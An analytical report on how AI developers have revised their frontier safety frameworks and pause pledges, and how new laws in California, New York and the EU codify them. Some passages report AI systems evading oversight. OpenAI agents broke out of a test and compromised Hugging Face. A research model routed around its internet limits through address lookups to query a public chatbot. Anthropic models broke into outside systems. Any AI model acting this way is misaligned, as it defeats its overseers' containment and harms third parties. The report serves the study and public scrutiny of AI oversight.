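Google DeepMind's framework would cover a model that is extremely good at manipulating voters, but OpenAI's and Meta's would not. Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework until the company moved the subject elsewhere in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely. Among other things, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow loss of trust in elections does not easily meet either of these two criteria.

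OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI also downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons to a research topic, partly because it could not study them fully outside classified settings. Both decisions narrowed the framework without breaking the Seoul promise, because the signatories had not agreed on a list of severe risks.

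Meta's 2025 framework places a model at the critical level if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described. If another developer's model already offered the same help, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the scenario. Meta could then release a model that it would have held back a year earlier, without changing its framework.

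In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said only that its response to such a model may include a hold. It also added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

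Leadership's power to overrule safety advice is clearest at OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs and decides whether the framework covers a borderline model. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove this override. It also complains that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body there could stop a release against executives' wishes. A written override is easier to criticize than an unclear line of authority, although the result may be the same if the chief executive insists on a launch.

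### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also introduced an escape clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

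There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If a rival has published a model that will help anyone break into a power grid, attackers will use that model, and OpenAI's strict safeguards will mainly inconvenience its own customers, including people who defend power grids. The clause is also more candid than an unwritten exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported the clause in the week it was published, and critics have been able to quote it since.

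However, the conditions are weaker than they look. Staying "more protective" than a developer with no safeguards requires very little, and a third company could then point to OpenAI's lowered standard to justify lowering its own. A second dangerous model also adds some risk, because it reaches more people and may fail in different ways, and OpenAI decides whether that added risk is meaningful.

The public announcement requirement may not cover every case. In a separate section on ordinary releases, OpenAI lists what its advisory group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, including the "baseline risk from other deployments". A rival's careless release can therefore influence a routine decision without OpenAI invoking the escape clause or telling the public.

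Whether the clause is compatible with the Seoul text depends on what "risks posed by a model" means. If it means the total harm that people could do with the model, a rival's behavior is irrelevant, and the promise not to deploy still applies. If it means only the harm the model adds to what is already possible, OpenAI's clause is a fair way to measure it. The text allows companies to define thresholds by "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors", which leaves room for the second reading. But it makes no exception for competition, and a reader in 2024 is unlikely to have expected that one company's recklessness could weaken another's commitment.

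In September 2026, OpenAI announced the upcoming release of Astra, its first model at the Critical level. It justified the release by citing the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

### Did Google break the pledge with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. It was among the strongest models available, but Google published no safety documentation with it. A product executive told TechCrunch that the launch was experimental and that Google had tested the model. The executive said a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and risks, would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a card about three weeks after the launch, but outside experts complained that it was thin and left out the results of the tests under Google DeepMind's own framework. Google later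 reported that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments and that the model at issue had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

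The accusation is hard to prove from the text of the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, but not a report on each model or a date for publishing one. The 2023 White House pledge supports the accusation better, because in it Google promised to publish a report for every significant new model within the pledge's scope. That pledge also set no deadline.

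Google's use of "experimental" is less convincing. Calling a model experimental does not make it less available to someone who wants to misuse it, and the Seoul text has no exception for trial versions. If a company could postpone its documentation for as long as it called a product experimental, the public would learn about the risks only after being exposed to them. Both sides accept that the Seoul commitments apply to the model, which makes this norm recognition in Stimmer's terms. The letter could not be referred to any body for a ruling, so the disagreement stayed open.

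### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. For the summer 2026 grades, it collected evidence on nine companies until June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain and explained their grades, which the institute averaged.

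| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did not fail the framework domain even though neither has a full framework. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the grades measure more than companies' voluntary actions. According to the institute's summary table, OpenAI's overall grade fell from the C+ of the previous edition, while Meta rose and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh.

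In the finding that attracted the most attention, the institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as they approach a red line, some by making the pledge depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

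The strength of the evidence varies across the four companies. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreat from pausing, and Google DeepMind's change of wording supports the charge. (The next section covers Anthropic's rewritten policy and its argument that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals.) OpenAI weakened its position with the clause on rivals, but it has not voided its pledge, because it kept a written promise to halt development of a Critical model. The institute's recommendations to Meta cover whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits, but not a pause.

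The Future of Life Institute also advocates for AI regulation. It organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and in early 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in the United States. It chose the seven reviewers, one of whom, Sneha Revanur, runs another advocacy group. Each reviewer could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. A grade of C+ is therefore mainly an informed opinion. The claim about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks.

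Some of the comments overstate what the texts allow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another reviewer, wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's clause does not permit that on its face, because the company must first find that its adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Companies have mostly answered such criticism in general terms. Reuters reported that Google DeepMind responded to the previous edition, in December 2025, by promising to keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, and that xAI sent an apparently automated message accusing the press of lying. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety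 standoff* (2026). By September, however, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems.

### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

The index's evidence ended in early June, just before the first serious test of the promise to halt. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

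In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was introducing stricter controls and "pausing internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" them. Work that met the controls continued, so this was milder than a halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless described the slower development as something the framework required.

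OpenAI could defend this in two ways. It could say that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out. That is a weak defense, because OpenAI reported in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It could also say that the halt lasts only until the new standard exists, and that it specified the standard on the same day. This reading fits the wording, but it makes the halt very short if the company can write the standard overnight, and most readers would have expected outsiders to see the standard before work resumed.

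OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. When it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18, the company was still planning the update and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the more secure environment. The stricter controls took time and substantial computing power, with the new monitoring system using about a fifth as much compute as the models it monitored.

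On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. Some of the evidence was impressive. In a test modeled on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping hackers, up from 59 percent. The framework set no threshold for this rate, so OpenAI had to decide for itself whether the remaining 8.5 percent was acceptable.

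### The September pause

On September 20 an unreleased OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access during training. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model first tried a test question, received the answer that the capital of France is Paris, and then sent 18 more questions.

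According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went off within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested it by attacking its own system again. It also decided never to resume training that model. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that work restarted on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

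OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this pause. A containment failure triggered it, and no model had crossed a new capability threshold. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it only to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. The argument that the framework required a pause is stronger for models at the Critical level, which need adequate safeguards throughout development. OpenAI could hardly claim to have these once the barrier to the internet had failed. But the company did not make this argument. It explained that its "safety case", a structured argument that a training run is safe, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

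In August OpenAI was lenient in applying an explicit instruction to halt, but in September it stopped more work than the text explicitly required. That decision counts in the company's favor, though OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. The Senate was investigating the July break-in, and the company had disclosed further incidents only hours before it announced the pause.

OpenAI has since been developing rules around what it did. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. By November, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes, a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to employee use and another before release. These requirements are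 stricter than those of 2025 because they apply at every stage, whether or not a model has reached the Critical level. The role of the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal watchdog, is vaguer. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group assessed the safeguards of every covered model.

### What the new laws require

Governments began codifying the commitments while the companies were still revising their frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognized way to comply with the binding AI Act.

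| | What it fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model at release and notify the state of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The thresholds, the safeguards and whether to halt |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office to oversee developers | The same |
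| EU code of practice | Four risks that every signatory must assess, a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and a duty to proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The risk levels and the test of what is acceptable |

SB 53 matters most when a company ignores its own policy. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. If such a company does not follow its published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, but a court could now decide what a phrase in a safety framework means, which only the company could do before.

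The law lets a company change the phrase, but a developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement is close to the evolving-science clause of the Seoul text, with a deadline added. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise to halt, as long as it explained why.

SB 53 would also have applied, at least in part, to the delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because developers must now publish their report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. The law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly so that others can develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to describe an experimental launch that way, but would have difficulty doing so for a product open to everyone.

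The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No other American state came as close to enacting the core of the Seoul promise. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. The final act sets fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

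The EU code contains a version of the promise. Signatories commit to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a company cannot narrow its list of risks as OpenAI did in 2025. They still write their own test of acceptability, but the AI Office can challenge it, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the act by other means.

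### One company, two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for regulators. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California's law and as the public summary of a fuller framework that the company maintains for the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

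OpenAI says its voluntary and legal frameworks serve different purposes and need different definitions. This is true but incomplete. The voluntary framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of casualties, while the legal one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had dropped harmful manipulation from its voluntary framework but includes it in the legal one because the EU code requires it. So far, OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

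A company can interpret a legal definition even when it copies it. California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths toward the total of 50, while OpenAI's document mentions only "fatalities". An accident that disabled sixty people would therefore meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's summary of it. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm.

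A company also has a legal motive for keeping two documents. Under SB 53, the state can enforce promises in the official framework, so lawyers will prefer to put only the minimum there and keep more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI's most demanding promise, to halt development of a Critical model, appears in its voluntary framework but not in the legal one. The legal document describes the same level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but it commits OpenAI only to not deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. It also omits the escape clause about rivals.

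Keeping the legal document separate from the voluntary one need not be cynical. If companies could be fined for breaking any voluntary promise, they might make fewer of them, and the public would lose the additional detail. The separation is also incomplete. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, wherever those statements appear. OpenAI's legal document also refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details on who approves releases.

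An early dispute shows why a company might want the distance. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model at that level "for large-scale internal deployment", and the group argued that OpenAI lacked these safeguards. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify the requirement.

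Both readings have some support in the text. The table lists the safeguard without any condition. But the description of the risk beside it has two parts, and the second, on models that could get around OpenAI's own controls, begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Before 2026 the argument would have been about the company's good faith, but under SB 53 it was about whether the company had broken the law. The framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators three months later does not contain the disputed sentence.

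None of the American laws requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework. OpenAI has since backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

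## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company interprets its own promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to stop building more powerful models whenever it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic wrote the policy, decides what it requires and approves every change to it. It loosened the text in several small steps and then, in February 2026, withdrew the promise to pause. Nine months later, it announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models on terms it set itself.

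### The promise of 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced the third version. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

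In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Under the one exception that depended on what others were doing, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

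An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards fell far short of this description. The promise was weaker at the higher levels. Anthropic would have to pause until it met the standard for the next level, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, so it could have ended a pause there by writing one that was easy to meet.

### Small edits in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic described version 2.0, of October 2024, as more flexible, but said it was maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new version also replaced the emergency exception with a wider one. This applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the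 danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

A careless competitor in California could trigger this exception, while the 2023 version required something like a rogue state. Six months later, OpenAI adopted a clause based on the same reasoning.

Anthropic also made smaller edits to the policy. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists several cases in which it fell short of its own rules. In most of these cases, it then changed the rule.

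| Earlier rule | What happened | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test models at least every three months | Anthropic finished one round three days late | Every six months (version 2.0) |
| Leave a sixfold margin of scaling between the tests and a threshold | Tests in one area were not designed to show this margin | An informal estimate of how further scaling would affect the results (version 2.0) |
| Define tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Anthropic decided that this added needless complexity | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level (version 2.1) |
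| Protect ASL-3 models from theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones | Anthropic decided that the risk did not warrant it | No protection required against any sophisticated insider (version 2.2) |

The three-day delay was trivial, and nobody outside the company would have known about it if Anthropic had not disclosed it. The company said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a three-month cycle forced teams to rush. That is plausible, but allowing a few extra days would have solved the problem, and Anthropic instead doubled the interval to six months. It kept a second trigger, which requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms), so a large jump in scale would still lead to tests before the six months were over.

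The change on insiders matters more. Anthropic made it in a footnote in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into operation. It argued that the ASL-3 threat came from many people getting an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But if a thief published the weights, a single theft would let anyone run the model without safeguards. Anthropic had narrowed its security promise just as the promise was about to apply, although it announced the change and gave its reasons.

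### Version 3.0 withdraws the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole text of its policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table listing what the company plans to do at each capability threshold beside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other developers do, but it wrote of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

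Anthropic's plans for itself mostly list work to be done, while its recommendations for the industry describe results. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, it recommends that the industry be able to argue convincingly that no user will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the support of a powerful state, and to show that malicious employees, including the chief executive, could not cause one. At the same threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, central logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behavior. It could complete all of this work and still fall short of the results it recommends. Anthropic excluded insiders in 2025, and the text now covers them again, but mostly in the recommendations for the industry.

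Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It would then wait until its own precautions matched theirs.

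Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that Anthropic was taking back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. He also complained that the new policy requires no check before deployment, so "You can just release things." He is right about the commitment but overstates the second point a little, because the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must still approve relevant releases. However, the policy no longer sets a standard that a model must meet for approval.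 Mowshowitz also wrote that Anthropic would not delay if it tried and failed to match careful competitors. That applies only to a third, weaker commitment in the policy, on copying a rival's cheap and effective safeguard.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and the level above it "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Reinterpreting ASL-4 this way would have kept the promise to pause in the text but made it meaningless. Anthropic instead rewrote the text and withdrew the promise openly, so critics could see what had been removed.

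### The argument that one company cannot pause

To justify the change, Anthropic first argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and so would have less to offer the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

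The company also explained why, in 2023, it had expected to avoid the dilemma. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the clear warning would move governments and other companies to act. But it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

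Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. This is a good reason to think a pause under the old policy might have lasted for years, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because the promise was meant for cases where a developer cannot secure its models.

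Any leading developer can make the same argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied some of their safeguards to what competitors do, and if each company waits for the others, none of them will stop. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to prevent this, but it depends on evidence about every competitor, so one reckless developer is enough to cancel it.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, argues that the company's reasoning ignores many of the effects a unilateral pause might have. For example, a leading company that gave up revenue to pause would give legislators better evidence that it believed its own warnings than another essay could. No one can know in advance whether legislators would act on it. Anthropic's prediction that rivals would take its place is equally untested, although competition between companies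 in 2026 makes that prediction more likely to be correct for a long pause.

The argument also leaves out the people who had relied on the promise. Anthropic listed among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks and that the policy had influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. An engineer who turned down another job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause would have had good reason to feel misled in 2026.

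Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so nobody could expect every detail to last. It also changed the text before its models reached the higher levels and before a pause was due. This is little comfort to someone who had relied on the promise, because the promise mattered most at those levels and Anthropic withdrew it as its models approached them.

### When has AI doubled the pace of research?

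In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a model could help build its successor, which could help build the next one even faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Version 2.1 split this threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

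On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the entry-level test with a threshold that a model would cross if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is probably a higher bar, because a company could automate the work of many junior researchers long before it doubled its overall pace of progress.

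Readers understood the new test in two ways. It could mean that AI had doubled the rate of progress in what AI systems can do overall, or that it had doubled the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published on April 2, Anthropic specified that the test referred to overall progress. The company called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two readings differ. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 50 days designing experiments, writing code and studying results, and 50 days waiting for computers to run the experiments. An AI assistant that doubles their productivity cuts their work to 25 days, but the computers still need 50. The project now takes 75 days, so research moves 1.33 times as fast, not twice as fast. In general, if *s* is the share of time that people spend working and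 their productivity is multiplied by *p*, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*p*).

| Share of the project that is human work | Speed-up if productivity doubles | Speed-up if productivity rises twelvefold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.85 times |
| 80% | 1.67 times | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 12 times |

Productivity and progress rise together only if the assistant speeds up every part of the project. The gap between them could be even larger if good ideas become harder to find, so that each completed project adds less than the last.

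Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. In an 11-week study of the company, the evaluator METR asked staff how much AI had increased their productivity. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated about 12 times, on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). These numbers are close to the first row of the table, but they don't confirm the model. In that row, progress can never be more than twice as fast, however productive the staff become, whereas METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The staff estimates are also weak evidence because they came from interviews and informal polls.

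The clarification mattered in practice, because the staff's answers would have put Anthropic far past the threshold under the productivity reading, while the reading it chose made the result a close call. The chosen reading fits the words "AI progress" better, so there is no good reason to accuse the company of changing their meaning, but it also gave Anthropic more time.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR checked this with access to a private version of the report and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it "plausible" that they had already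 crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

METR published the review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for its upcoming sale of shares to the public. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the current policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. The current policy also has a more demanding baseline, which includes the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI.

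One defense of the rewrite is that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from finding that it had crossed a threshold, though the company did not make this argument in its February announcement. Such a finding could have forced it to stop until it had safeguards that might not exist, and the evidence was ambiguous enough to justify a different finding. The two decisions of 2026 fit this account. In February, under the old rules, Anthropic found that an increasingly doubtful case fell below the threshold, and in November, under the new rules, it declared a threshold met based on a forecast.

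However, the November declaration is not strong evidence for the defense. A company can be sued for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so Anthropic may have made the declaration more because of its lawyers than because of the new policy. The declaration was also easier to make because it required less. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and nothing in version 3.0 required it to stop training unless it was clearly ahead or all its rivals were careful. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was also considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

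### Risk reports, the roadmap and who checks them

Version 3.0 of the policy gave Anthropic several new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report explaining how dangerous its models are, what it has done about that, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports must also cover internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The public can now learn more about the company's reasoning than under the earlier policy, which focused mainly on whether a model was below a threshold or had the right safeguards.

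The other main addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. Anthropic calls them public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an automated method for finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programs, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal on October 6, nearly three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, which makes it more useful than most of the pledges made at the White House, but Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

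Anthropic does most of the checking itself. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the risk reports and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If Anthropic justifies a decision mainly by pointing out that other developers' models are dangerous too, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is a group meant to represent the public interest, and has a say in who sits on the board. The board must approve changes to the policy, but the trust only has to be consulted.

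Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers see a nearly complete version, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments. A third party must also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. In April 2026, the company strengthened the system by letting the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

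In an outside review in 2026, METR found that Anthropic had been closer to the threshold than the public report suggested, and it published this finding shortly before the company's stock market debut. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

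Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also means that a company can tell the public less about its progress as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can now rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement on the 2023 system, but they still cannot check most of the evidence themselves.

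### The release pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing down AI development. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (passage quoted in full in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, were not yet good enough for more capable models, and the pause would last until the company had improved them. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

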